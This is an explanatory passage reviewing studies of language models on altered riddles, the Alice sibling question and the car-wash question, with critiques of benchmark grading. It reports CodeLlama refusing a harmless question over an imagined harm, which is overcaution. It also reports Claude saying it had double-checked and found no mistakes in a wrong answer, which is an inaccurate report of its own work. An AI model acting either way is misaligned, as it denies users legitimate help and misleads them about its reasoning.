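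With 15, 15 and 17, none of this is needed, because the purple and yellow chameleons can pair off and all turn maroon. Gemini 1.5 Pro's answer does not include this solution and relies on remainders instead. It gives 47 maroon chameleons a remainder of 1 and concludes that the answer is no, but the remainder is actually 2, which matches the starting position. o1's answer uses a similar argument without the error and concludes yes. This counts as correct, although the argument shows only that the remainders allow an all-maroon island, not how to reach one.

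Malek and colleagues therefore also read the solutions and marked any steps or assumptions that seemed to come from the original puzzle. They did this for eight of the ten models, excluding o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which often gave only a final answer. By their counts, the eight models gave 477 wrong answers, of which 392 (82%) contained steps or assumptions from the original puzzle and 214 (45%) gave almost exactly the original solution. Steps or assumptions from the original puzzle also appeared in 54 correct answers.

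This is more direct evidence of recall than an accuracy score is, but it depends on judgement. One person usually assessed each answer, and a sensible step can appear in the solutions to both versions of a puzzle.

Some of the wrong answers also differ from the answer to the original puzzle. In one original, a drawer holds green, black and blue socks, and you must take four in the dark to be sure of a matching pair. When all the socks are green, two are enough, but Gemini 1.5 Pro answered eleven. It reasoned that you might first pick one sock from each of the ten pairs, which would be right if every pair were a different colour.

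### What a gain after retelling shows

A gain on Malek and colleagues' 64 retold twins, such as the one about football fans, suggests recall because the twins keep the same logic and remove only the familiar wording. The nine models tested gained between 5 and 19 points. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52%, o1 from 50% to 59% and DeepSeek-R1 from 67% to 73%. o3 rose from 75% to 80%, a difference of only about three puzzles. On this subset, o3 also did slightly better on the altered puzzles than on the originals (73%).

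The way the items were selected probably inflates these gains. Malek and colleagues looked for altered puzzles that fooled a model but kept only twins that a model could solve. Puzzles differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to fame, such as clumsy phrasing, so models might have done better on the twins even if they had not memorized the famous originals. One could measure this inflation by applying the same two filters to trivial puzzles with no famous original.

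The gains are also smaller than one might expect if recall caused nearly all of the errors. GPT-4o failed 67% of the altered puzzles in this subset and still failed 48% of the twins. Yet in the full set, 63 of its 78 wrong answers contained material from the originals. One possible explanation is that retelling a puzzle changes the words but keeps the structure. A puzzle in which fans of three clubs convert each other is still recognizably the chameleon puzzle, so GPT-4o may still recall the old solution. Or it may just be bad at some of these questions, and the twins can't show which explanation is right.

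### Warning the model that the wording is intended

Yan and colleagues tested the typo explanation by telling the model, before each problem, that the problem was guaranteed to be correct and should be taken literally.

The warning raised the average score on the altered problems by only about 5 points, so most of the drop remained. It helped o1 more than most models, raising its score from 29.9% to 41.0%, but this recovered only a fifth of its drop. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 22.7% to 26.3%. Typo repair seems to be a real part of the problem for o1 and a small part for most of the others.

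Yan and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning often acknowledged what the altered problem seemed to say, then treated it as the usual problem anyway. Jang and colleagues describe much the same behaviour, which they call "Input Distrust". Models that didn't reason before answering were more likely to show no sign of noticing the change.

The warning also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems, from 81.9% to 44.4%. For example, when given the warning and asked whether a coin game was fair, Gemini replied that the problem had no answer because it didn't define "fair". A user who added the warning to every question would probably be worse off with that model.

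Examples helped about as much as the warning, or somewhat more. The researchers tried these on all the models but highlight nine:

- Showing the original problem and its solution first raised the average score on the altered version by 5.2 points. Combined with the warning, it raised it by 12.5.
- Showing five other altered problems with their solutions raised it by 10.3 points.

o1's best score was 49.4%, when given both the original problem and the warning. That is surprisingly low for a model that could compare the altered puzzle with the original.

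The models did worst on the problems without a solution. No model recognized more than 15% of them as unsolvable unaided, and DeepSeek-R1 recognized about 3%. With the warning and one example of an unsolvable problem, GPT-4.5 reached 58% and o1 41%, but DeepSeek-R1 reached only 11%. The example shows that some problems have no solution, so these scores are more like an upper limit on what a user could expect from a general warning.

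### Prompts that ask for structured thinking

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried a longer prompt based on an analysis of the models' mistakes. They broke 50 written solutions from the five open models into steps, and each step into a premise and a conclusion. A step can go wrong in three ways. In a deductive failure, the premise is right but the conclusion doesn't follow. In a compounded failure, the premise and conclusion are both wrong. In what they call fortuitous correctness, a wrong premise happens to lead to a right conclusion.

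They also sorted the wrong premises by cause. A premise may distort the puzzle's facts, add an assumption, rest on too little evidence or carry over an earlier mistake. A conclusion may be wrong because the premise was wrong, the model failed to rule out a candidate or the logic was bad.

About half of the steps were sound, and roughly 25% to 35% were deductive or compounded failures. The most common fault in the premises was too little evidence, at 24% to 27%, followed by unsupported assumptions, at 21% to 23%. But GPT-4o did the large-scale sorting and agreed with the human annotators only 71% of the time, so differences of two or three points between categories mean little.

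More importantly, none of the categories shows whether a mistake came from the original puzzle, so this breakdown can't support the paper's claim that recall dominates the errors. The coin-flipping ants could count as a distorted fact or an unsupported assumption, but so could an error that has nothing to do with memory.

The prompt has three stages. The model must read the problem twice and list what it is given, then solve it one step at a time, then check the answer against the question. Among other things, the prompt forbids using memorized solutions and making assumptions about missing information. If something is missing, the model should say so.

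All five open models improved with the prompt. InternLM gained the most, going from 26.8% to 36.9%, and Llama 3.1 the least, from 30.9% to 35.6%. Qwen 2.5 7B went from 49.7% to 56.4%. The researchers report a gain of about 10% for the commercial models. They developed the prompt by testing it on benchmark problems and adding a rule whenever they saw a new kind of failure, so it may work less well on puzzles they hadn't seen. Even on the benchmark problems, four of the five open models still got more than 60% wrong with the prompt.

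### Why the scores can't be put on one scale

All three studies found that a high score on a famous puzzle poorly predicts how a model will do on a slightly different one, and that the errors often contain pieces of the old solution. The two studies that tried to fix the problem with prompts recovered only part of the lost performance. The results are otherwise hard to compare because some of the altered items have questionable answers and each study graded differently.

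One RoR-Bench problem has a police officer running at 5 m/s after a thief who is 100 metres ahead and runs at 3 m/s. The officer gains 2 metres every second and needs 50 seconds to catch him. The altered version adds that the thief hasn't noticed the officer, and the answer in the key changes to 20 seconds. That is right only if the thief is standing still, which the problem doesn't specify. He could be running from the scene without looking back. Under this key, an answer of 50 counts as a recall error, though many careful readers would give the same answer.

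In another puzzle, four people have to cross a river within 17 minutes with one swimming ring. In the original, they have to keep bringing the ring back, and crossing takes exactly 17 minutes. In the altered version, three of them can swim, so they can all be across in 10. The task is still to cross within 17 minutes, so the old plan is still a correct answer, though an inefficient one. Yan and colleagues nevertheless treat it as a failure when o1 has someone bring the ring back.

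Mukhopadhyay and colleagues pose a question about a dog that crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without getting any fur wet. The model must choose whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald, and the correct answer is that the dog is bald. This is a new trick question rather than a trivial version of a famous puzzle, so a model could get it wrong without recalling an earlier puzzle.

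The grading also differs. Malek and colleagues had people mark the final answers in their main test. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues had three people mark the commercial models' answers, counting partly correct and doubtful ones as wrong. For the open models, they used an automatic grader that agreed with the human marks on the commercial models about 96% of the time. In their table, the small Qwen 2.5 7B scored 49.7%, well above GPT-4o at 29.5% and slightly above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That result is odd enough to be worth checking by hand before anyone builds on it.

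Yan and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade all the answers on RoR-Bench. They had to tell it firmly not to question the answer key, because otherwise it criticized the altered problems instead of grading the answers. When they checked its grades for o1 by hand, they found 20 debatable cases among 314. In 12 of them, o1 had identified the change but assumed the usual conditions anyway. In seven it had given a different valid answer, and in one the grader was wrong. Even if all 20 were altered problems and o1 deserved credit for every one, its score on the altered problems would rise by only about 13 points and would still be over 40 points below its score on the originals.

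On a smaller set of problems whose answers a program can check, DeepSeek-R1 scored 92.2% on the originals and 37.4% on the altered versions. So the large drop on RoR-Bench doesn't depend on GPT-4o's judgement, though DeepSeek-R1 scored noticeably higher on these altered problems than on those in the full set.

None of this fully explains why o1 got 59.8% of Malek and colleagues' altered puzzles right but only 29.9% of those on RoR-Bench, when its scores on the originals were almost identical. The unsolvable problems aren't the main reason, since excluding them would raise its RoR-Bench score only to about 34%. Malek and colleagues kept alterations that fooled models, which should have made their set harder. But if they mostly checked against models that answer without reasoning first, this selection would have had little effect on o1's score. The Chinese wording and the debatable answer keys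 may also contribute to the difference. Both datasets are public, so someone could measure how much of the difference comes from the puzzles by running the same current models on both and having the same people mark the answers.

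## Questions about family relations

Alice has four sisters and one brother. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is five, because Alice is his sister too, but in 2024 even the best chat models mostly answered four.

*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) is by researchers mainly at LAION, an open research group, and at a supercomputing centre in Jülich, Germany. They had looked at maths-competition problems for children aged seven to ten and wanted something even simpler. They started with a question about four brothers and one sister, assuming that most current models would have no trouble, and were surprised when most struggled.

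In the general form, Alice has N brothers and M sisters. Each brother has M + 1 sisters, because Alice is also his sister. If Alice has three brothers and six sisters, for example, each brother has seven sisters. The number of brothers doesn't affect the answer.

### The same question with different numbers

The fullest results come from Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*. They asked the question in four versions:

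| Version | Alice's siblings, in the order given | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 brothers, 6 sisters | 7 |
| 2 | 2 sisters, 4 brothers | 3 |
| 3 | 4 sisters, 1 brother | 5 |
| 4 | 4 brothers, 1 sister | 2 |

They combined each version with three prompts: a plain request for a solution, a request to think carefully and double-check, and an instruction to give only the final answer. They collected at least 30 answers from each model for each combination.

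The models in this first experiment date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are out of date. With the two prompts that allowed an explanation, GPT-4o averaged 59% over the four versions, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most of the others scored far lower. Meta's Llama 3 70B, which scored 93% on GSM8K's school arithmetic problems, got the Alice question right 5% of the time over all three prompts. Cohere's Command R+ never got it right.

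Results differed greatly between versions, which the averages do not show. GPT-4 answered each version 60 times per prompt. With every prompt, it was almost always right on version 4, which has four brothers and one sister, and almost always wrong on version 3, which has four sisters and one brother. Whether someone concluded that GPT-4 could solve the problem would have depended on which of these two versions they asked.

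Nezhurina and colleagues call these versions equal in structure and difficulty. But the order changes as well as the numbers, since versions 2 and 3 mention the sisters first while 1 and 4 mention the brothers first. Four versions are too few to separate the effect of the order from that of the numbers.

The settings may also have exaggerated the swings. The researchers ran the models at a temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, of 0.1, so the models nearly always took the most probable option. Suppose the answer depends on one token, and at the ordinary temperature of 1 a model would write "four" 60% of the time and "five" 40%. At 0.1 it would write "four" about 98% of the time, so a slight preference for a wrong answer would look like complete failure. The researchers report that the main pattern stayed the same at other settings, so this is unlikely to explain everything.

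They also compare their results with an earlier study that varied GSM8K problems in a similar way. GPT-4o's accuracy varied by 7 points in that study and by 67 points on the Alice question. They suspect the variation was smaller on GSM8K because GPT-4o had seen those problems in training. A more mundane explanation is that the earlier study scored whole sets of questions, so gains on some could cancel losses on others.

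### Confident explanations for the wrong number

The usual wrong answer is M, the number of sisters the question gives for Alice. On version 3, the better models mostly answered four and otherwise gave the correct answer, five, so asking several times and taking the most common answer would have lowered their accuracy. Adding the two numbers in version 3 also gives five, so a model that combined numbers at random would sometimes have been right by luck.

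In a typical explanation, Claude 3 Opus wrote that Alice's brother belongs to the same family, that all of Alice's sisters are his sisters too, and that he therefore has as many sisters as she does. The first two steps are right, but the third leaves out Alice, who is also his sister. The prompt included an instruction to double-check, and Claude wrote that it had done so and found no mistakes.

That reasoning works for a very similar question, how many brothers Alice's sister has. The answer is the number of brothers Alice has, because Alice isn't a brother and doesn't need to be added to the count. Claude's explanation wrongly applies the same rule to sisters.

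Llama 3 70B called the version with one sister a classic lateral thinking puzzle, identified the sister as Alice herself and gave the answer as one. CodeLlama 70B refused to answer, citing possible harm to a person with Down syndrome, although the question mentions no such person. Command R+ called its wrong answer definitive. When the researchers told models that their answer was wrong and asked them to reconsider, the models often gave a longer explanation for the same wrong number.

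### Half-siblings and Alice's sex

One could object that the question has no single answer. If Alice's brother is only her half-brother, he may have sisters who aren't related to her, and some of her sisters may not be related to him. Also, if Alice were a boy, each brother would have M sisters, which is the usual wrong answer.

Nezhurina and colleagues assume that all the siblings have the same parents, as most readers of a short puzzle would. The question calls Alice "she", and in some runs they also stated explicitly that Alice is female. They don't report testing any people, so their claim that adults find the question easy is a plausible assumption.

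The swings in accuracy between versions are a better reply to the objection about half-siblings, because all four versions are ambiguous in the same way. If GPT-4 had taken half-siblings into account, it should have done so on version 4 as well, where it was nearly always right. A model that did this should also say that the number can't be determined, but the models gave a number and often called it certain. Command R+ did once raise the possibility that some of the siblings might identify as non-binary, but this only led it to other wrong answers.

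The researchers also wrote a version about friends. Alice has three male friends and six female friends. They are all friends with each other and have no other friends. How many female friends does a male friend of Alice have? The answer is again seven, the six women and Alice. Half-siblings can't affect the answer here, but GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus still did much better with some numbers of friends than with others.

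### Could the models add and follow family terms?

A model might fail the original question because it can't add or doesn't understand words like "sister". Nezhurina and colleagues checked this with three simpler questions about Alice's family: how many siblings she has, how many girls there are in total and how many brothers her sister has. They chose the numbers so that the correct answers were the same as in the original, and ran each version 60 times.

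Version 3 is the neatest comparison because two of the control questions start from the same sentence, in which Alice has four sisters and one brother, and all three questions have the answer five. Alice has 4 + 1 = 5 siblings, there are 4 + 1 = 5 girls in total, and her brother has five sisters. Models that nearly always failed the question about the brother's sisters did well on the two control questions, and most of the swings disappeared.

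The question about the sister's brothers is a weak control because a model can answer it correctly by copying a number from the text. Copying also produces the usual wrong answer to the Alice question, so a model that always copied would pass the control and fail the original without understanding either.

Models do much better on the question about the girls. It requires them to recognize that Alice is a girl and add her to her sisters, the step missing from Claude's explanation, so they had the knowledge needed to solve the Alice question. Perhaps the words "in total" led them to include Alice, while the original question requires them to work out that she is one of her brother's sisters.

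NuminaMath-7B, a specialized model that had won a 2024 competition for AI systems by solving 29 of 50 olympiad-style problems, did less well on this control. Its accuracy was close to zero on the Alice question. Its accuracy on the number of girls also changed a lot with the numbers in the problem, so its trouble may start with counting the girls.

### Cousins and colleagues

The harder version is about cousins. Alice has one sister and one brother. Her mother's sister has no children but has six nephews and nieces. Her father's brother has two sons and five nephews and nieces. How many cousins does Alice's sister have?

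The mother's sister has six nephews and nieces. Three of them are Alice and her two siblings, so the other three are cousins. The uncle on the father's side has five nephews and nieces, including the same three siblings, so the other two are cousins. His two sons are also cousins, which makes four on that side. Alice's sister therefore has 3 + 4 = 7 cousins.

GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus averaged below 20% on this version. It is less convincing evidence than the original because answering it requires more assumptions. For example, an aunt's nephews and nieces may include her husband's relatives, who aren't Alice's cousins. But the question has a natural reading, and OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, answered according to it nearly every time with every set of numbers. The smaller o1-mini scored close to zero, although OpenAI had reported that it beat o1-preview on competition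 mathematics.

Because o1-preview did so well on the question about cousins, the researchers wrote another about two groups of colleagues. Alice has three male and six female colleagues, and Bob has one male and two female colleagues. Within each group, everyone is a colleague of everyone else, and only one person, a woman called Matilda, is in both. The model has to work out how many female colleagues Matilda has. The answer is seven, because Alice's group has Alice and five other women, and Bob's has one other woman. o1-preview answered correctly less than 60% of the time with some numbers and more than 80% of the time with others.

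### Results for reasoning models

By the time the researchers tested more reasoning models, the original question had been public for months and might have been in the training data, so they used the questions about friends, cousins and colleagues instead. Reasoning models did far better on average than the largest models without reasoning training, which stayed well below 20%. But most of the reasoning models still did much better with some numbers than with others.

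The table compares accuracy on the question about friends with accuracy on MATH-500, a set of high-school competition problems. "Distilled" models learned by imitating reasoning that another model wrote.

| Model | MATH-500 | Question about friends |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B (distilled) | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | 94.5% | 53.7% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
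| R1-Distilled-Llama-8B | 89.1% | 15.0% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-7B | 92.8% | 10.7% |
| OpenThoughts3-7B (distilled) | 90.0% | 7.0% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

All eight models solved roughly 90% or more of the competition problems, but those scores were a poor predictor of how they did on the questions about friends. The smallest models did badly on those questions. s1.1 did best, although its developers had trained it on only about a thousand examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. So a model doesn't need much of this training to improve, and the examples don't have to be questions about Alice.

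R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B, in the last row, got almost nothing right, while another 32-billion-parameter model with similar training came first. Such a consistent failure could mean that the model misread the question the same way each time, so someone should read its answers before treating the score as a measure of its reasoning.

OpenAI's o3-mini averaged above 70% accuracy over the three kinds of question. In their main results, Nezhurina and colleagues describe its swings in accuracy as weak, but their appendix shows that on the question about colleagues, the model was right more than 90% of the time when Alice had one female colleague and less than 10% of the time when she had six.

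Those two versions have the same structure but may not be equally hard. If Alice has only one female colleague, that colleague must be Matilda. If Alice has six, Matilda is one of them, and it is easier to mistakenly count her as her own colleague. Even so, a drop from over 90% to under 10% is large for such a small change.

The study appeared in a journal in January 2026, but the newest OpenAI model it tested, o3-mini, is from January 2025. The results don't cover the reasoning models people use in late 2026, and there's no good reason to assume those models still fail in the same way.

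Testing newer models on the original question would now be difficult, because its answer is public. Nezhurina and colleagues think this had already affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, about a month after the question became public. It was nearly always right on the original and on a version with Bob in Alice's place. It did badly on a version that they hadn't published yet: Alice and Bob are sister and brother, Alice has three sisters and Bob has six brothers, so how many brothers does Alice have? (Seven, including Bob.)

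To show that leaked questions could have this effect, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original question. Its accuracy on that question rose from near zero to near 100% for most of the numbers used in it. The model also learned the version that replaces Alice with Bob, but still did badly on the version that includes both.

The experiment shows that leaked examples could produce Claude's pattern of results, but not that they did. A month is a short time for a new puzzle to get into a finished model's training data, though developers can add data late. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may also have learned from similar family questions, or improved in a way that didn't carry over to the new wording.

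### The surgeon who is the boy's father

The surgeon riddle, unlike the Alice question, has a famous answer. A boy and his father are in a car crash, and an ambulance takes the boy to hospital. The surgeon looks at him and says, "I can't operate on this boy, he's my son." How is that possible? The stock answer is that the surgeon is his mother. People often miss this answer because they assume that a surgeon is a man.

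In *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning* (npj Digital Medicine, 2025), Shelly Soffer, Vera Sorin, Girish Nadkarni and Eyal Klang used an altered version of the riddle which stated that the boy's father was the surgeon. Some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother.

This is a clear recall error. The answer is in the text, but the model gives the original riddle's answer, which contradicts it. The gender stereotype the riddle is known for can't be the cause, because assuming that surgeons are men would have led to the right answer for the altered version.

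Ambiguity is also a poor excuse for answering that the surgeon is the boy's mother. If a version of the riddle keeps the father in the car and also says that the surgeon is the boy's father, a reader might conclude that the boy has two fathers, or a father and a stepfather, but neither reading makes the surgeon his mother. The model could have treated the statement about the surgeon as a mistake and corrected it, but a user is unlikely to add that statement by accident.

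A single riddle can't show how often models make this kind of mistake, and the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. The result mainly adds a well-known example to the larger sets of altered riddles and puzzles.

The Alice question needs a different explanation from the surgeon riddle. The wrong answer "his mother" comes from the original riddle, and the altered text never identifies the surgeon that way. When asked how many sisters Alice's brother has, models that get it wrong usually give the number of sisters Alice has in the question. That answer changes with the question, so the models can't be repeating a memorized number.

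Training on the Alice question taught Llama 3.1 8B to answer it correctly, but knowing the original surgeon riddle better would probably make a model more likely to get the altered version wrong, as happened with the riddles in the Princeton study.

Memory may still contribute indirectly to the Alice errors. Llama 3 70B treated the question as a classic puzzle and looked for a trick. Models have presumably also been trained on many family questions that they could answer by repeating a number from the text. Either tendency could produce a wrong answer here without the model recalling a memorized answer.

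## Whether to walk or drive to the car wash

On February 15, 2026, Kévin, a user of the social network Mastodon, posted a question that, like the Alice question, had no stock answer for a model to repeat. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. Kévin had tried the question on ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral, and all four recommended walking.

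The question depends on an unstated constraint and mentions a short distance, which is usually a good reason to walk. The question spread quickly. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, counted 1,499 points and 943 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The developer Ryan Allen turned it into a public set of tests. According to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think it means*, sceptics on social media took the answers as confirmation that AI isn't very intelligent, while other people blamed the question for leaving out information. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, thought the failures came mostly from small models and models with thinking switched off.

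### Fifty-three models and 10,000 people

The first large test came out four days after the Mastodon post. Wunderlich (2026) reports the results in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, written for Opper, a company that sells developers access to many models through one service. The article ends by recommending "context engineering". Opper sells tools for this, so it benefits if readers conclude that models are unreliable without help.

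Each model got the question with no other instructions. It had to choose "drive" or "walk" and fill in a field with its reasoning, so it couldn't ask where the car was or answer that it depends. On a single run, 11 of the 53 models chose "drive". Opper then asked every model ten more times:

| Times the model chose "drive" | Models |
|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite) |
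| 8 of 10 | GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning |
| 7 of 10 | GPT-5 |
| 1 to 6 of 10 | 12 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2.5 |
| 0 of 10 | 33 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and every Llama and Mistral model |

Ten runs are enough to separate the top of this table from the bottom, but not to separate neighbouring rows. A model that chooses "drive" 90% of the time would choose it in all ten runs about 35% of the time. The list also counts Gemini 2.5 Pro twice, once through a European service, and the two entries scored 4 and 2.

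Hay's explanation fits only some of these results. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small, older model, was right every time, while Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro, a reasoning model, was never right. However, Opper used each provider's default settings, and some models, such as GPT-5.4, have thinking off by default. The test therefore can't show how GPT-5.2 would have done with thinking on.

Some of the right answers had bad explanations. In the single run, Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive" on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes more pollution than driving 50 metres. In the ten later runs, it gave the same argument but answered "walk" every time.

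Opper also had the polling company Rapidata ask 10,000 people the question with the same two choices, and 71.5% chose "drive". Wunderlich had expected a much higher figure. The article claims that people beat 48 of the 53 models, but seven models scored above 71.5%, so the correct number is 46.

It's unclear why the other 28.5% chose "walk". Some may have tapped a button without reading the question, and the article doesn't mention any check for this. But half of the random answers would be "drive", so if everyone who read the question properly chose "drive", 57% of the participants must have answered at random. That seems too many, so a fair number of people probably did read the question, which is easy to get wrong at a glance, and chose "walk".

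### How the answer changes with distance

The wrong answers usually mentioned that 50 metres is a short walk. In *The Model Says Walk* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues tested how much the distance matters. The paper first appeared in March, and a later version adds results from July.

They used seven models that anyone can download, which let them read the probabilities of the possible answers directly. They gave each model the question, added the word "Final:" and compared the probability that the next word was "walk" with the probability that it was "drive". The score is the log-odds of walking:

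s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

Walking is more probable than driving when the score is positive, and less probable when it is negative. A score of +2.2 means walking is about 9 times as probable as driving, and a score of −2.4 means driving is about 11 times as probable as walking.

The researchers asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, wording the question in six ways. They also asked about filling the tank at a petrol station 50 metres away and replacing a flat tyre at a shop 80 metres away. Six of the seven models preferred walking to the car wash in every wording. Across all three situations, those six preferred driving in only 9 of 108 cases.

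Li and colleagues then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked the same models about going to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far.

If the models treated the need for the car as a strict condition, distance wouldn't affect their answer to the car wash question. The score would stay at the same negative value, which means "drive", from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Li and colleagues call this gating.

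Every model's preference for walking to the car wash weakened with distance along an S-shaped curve. The curve was similar to the one for the coffee shop, but lower. At 10 metres, for example, Qwen3-32B scored +8.4 for the coffee shop and +4.9 for the car wash. The need for the car cut the odds of walking by a factor of about 33, but the model was still more than 100 times as likely to choose walking as driving.

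| Model | Average score on the car wash question | Average shift from coffee shop to car wash | Prefers driving to the car wash from | Prefers driving to the coffee shop from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +13.8 | −10.1 | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +4.7 | −4.9 | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | +12.0 | −7.1 | 500 m | 3 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +5.9 | −2.9 | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.2 | −2.4 | 1 km | 3 km |
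| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.3 | −2.0 | 3 km | never |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.4 | −2.5 | 10 m | 500 m |

The numbers in the models' names give their size in billions of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. Among the four Qwen3 models, the preference for walking didn't change steadily with size. It was strongest in the smallest model, weaker in the 8B model, stronger again in the 14B model and weaker again in the largest.

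GPT-OSS-120B is the exception, because it preferred driving to the car wash in all six wordings. But its curve has the same shape as the others, and the need for the car moved its score about as much as it moved that of GPT-OSS-20B, which got the question wrong. The larger model started with a weaker preference for walking, scoring only +0.9 even for coffee 10 metres away, so a small shift was enough to make it prefer driving.

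The correlation between the two curves was at least 0.80 for every model in all three situations, but any two curves that fall with distance will correlate. The shift is also not very constant for the smaller models. For Qwen3-8B, it is 8.8 at 10 metres but averages 4.9. The lack of a flat line is better evidence against gating than the correlation.

Li and colleagues also ran a masking test that replaced either the goal or the distance with a blank, a vague phrase or a phrase with the opposite implication. Replacing the distance shifted every model towards driving. Replacing the goal usually had a smaller effect, and not always in the same direction. This suggests that the distance affects the answer more, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the replacement. With opposite phrases, the distance had between 4 and 38 times as much effect as the goal, while with vague phrases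 the goal had more effect on GPT-OSS-120B. The replacements aren't equally strong, because "not far from my home" still suggests a short distance while "100km away" is extreme. Changing the goal also seems to leave the words "carwashing store" in the next sentence, so a model could still infer why the person is going. The researchers treat the test as only a rough indication.

A bigger problem is that the method doesn't let the model write anything before it answers. By this measure, GPT-OSS-20B favoured walking over driving to a coffee shop 100 kilometres away, which it presumably wouldn't recommend in a normal reply. The measure was also wrong about GPT-OSS-120B, which chose "drive" in only one of Opper's ten runs. Elsewhere in the paper, the models wrote ordinary answers to questions that required something to be at the destination. GPT-OSS-120B got 31.7% right, while Qwen3.5-27B, which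 had preferred walking on all 18 earlier questions, got 78.3%. The distance curves show a model's immediate preference, which can differ from what it eventually recommends.

### Whether "drive" means the model considered the car

A model could also choose "drive" because it tends to pick the more cautious option, without accounting for the need to bring the car. One way to test for this is to change the purpose of the trip. If someone only wants to pick up a gift card from a car wash five minutes away, they can walk. A model that accounted for the need to bring the car should switch to "walk", while one that favours driving will still choose "drive".

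For a larger test of this kind, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions. In one pair, a person has to move a couch in one question and a lamp in the other, which changes whether they need a vehicle. Five people judged each question, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four of them agreed on the answer to each question. Ten models answered every question seven times in July 2026.

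The last column of the table covers only the 16 pairs in which something has to be at the destination, as in the car wash question.

| Model | Right when the constraint applied | Followed the constraint after it was removed | Right when something had to be at the destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 96% |
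| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 19% | 96% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 47% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 25% | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 28% |

Li and colleagues subtract the second column from the first to get a score they call selectivity. A perfect model would score 1, and a model that always chose the cautious option would score 0. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.82. It never missed a constraint that applied, but on 19 of the 100 pairs it usually gave the cautious answer to both versions. The people who checked the questions scored 0.87, which is probably too high, because questions were kept or dropped based on whether these people agreed.

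Opus 4.6 did worst of the nine models on the Princeton study's altered riddles, but here it got every question of the car wash type right. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on both. So being misled by a familiar riddle and overlooking an unstated constraint seem to be different weaknesses.

Questions of the car wash type were the hardest for most models. The ten models together answered 73% of them correctly, compared with at least 92% for each of the other types. When someone asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on their car, the models chose "drive" 46% of the time.

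The car wash question, which started the whole discussion, isn't one of the 100 pairs. It and 14 other candidates failed the human check after one rewrite. The requirements included natural wording as well as agreement on the answer, and the paper doesn't record which of them the question missed.

### A template that makes the model state the goal

Jo, an independent researcher, looked for a prompt that would correct the mistake. Jo develops InterviewMate, a product that coaches people during live job interviews, and had noticed that it answered "drive" when well-known chatbots answered "walk". In the first study, Jo tried to identify which part of the product's prompt was responsible. As the product's developer, Jo had a commercial interest in finding that the prompt was well designed.

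Part of the prompt was the STAR (situation, task, action, result) template, which job candidates use to organize their answers. The model has to describe the situation, state what the person needs to accomplish, choose an action that achieves it and describe the outcome.

Jo put the car at 100 metres from the car wash and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times with each of six prompts:

| Prompt | Answered "drive" |
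|---|---|
| The question alone | 0 of 20 |
| Told to act as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Adviser, with facts about the user and the car | 6 of 20 |
| Adviser, with STAR | 17 of 20 |
| Adviser, with STAR and the facts | 19 of 20 |
| All of these, with further background | 20 of 20 |

The difference between 6 and 17 is too large to be luck. The last two rows differ by a single answer, so Jo's claim that the further background adds five percentage points has little support.

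Jo's explanation is that the "task" step makes the model write down the goal before it chooses. Once the model has written that the car needs to get to the car wash, "drive" is the natural continuation. The step was about getting the car there in all 17 correct answers and about getting the person there in the three wrong ones.

A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), tested the same short prompt on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered "drive" 100 times out of 100. Thinking mode was off, so any reasoning had to appear in the answer. Jo didn't ask Sonnet 4.6 the question without the STAR template, so the study can't separate the template's effect from the newer model's. In a later discussion between models, recorded by Opper, Sonnet 4.6 wrote that its first answer had been wrong, which makes it less likely that the model would have been right every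 time without help.

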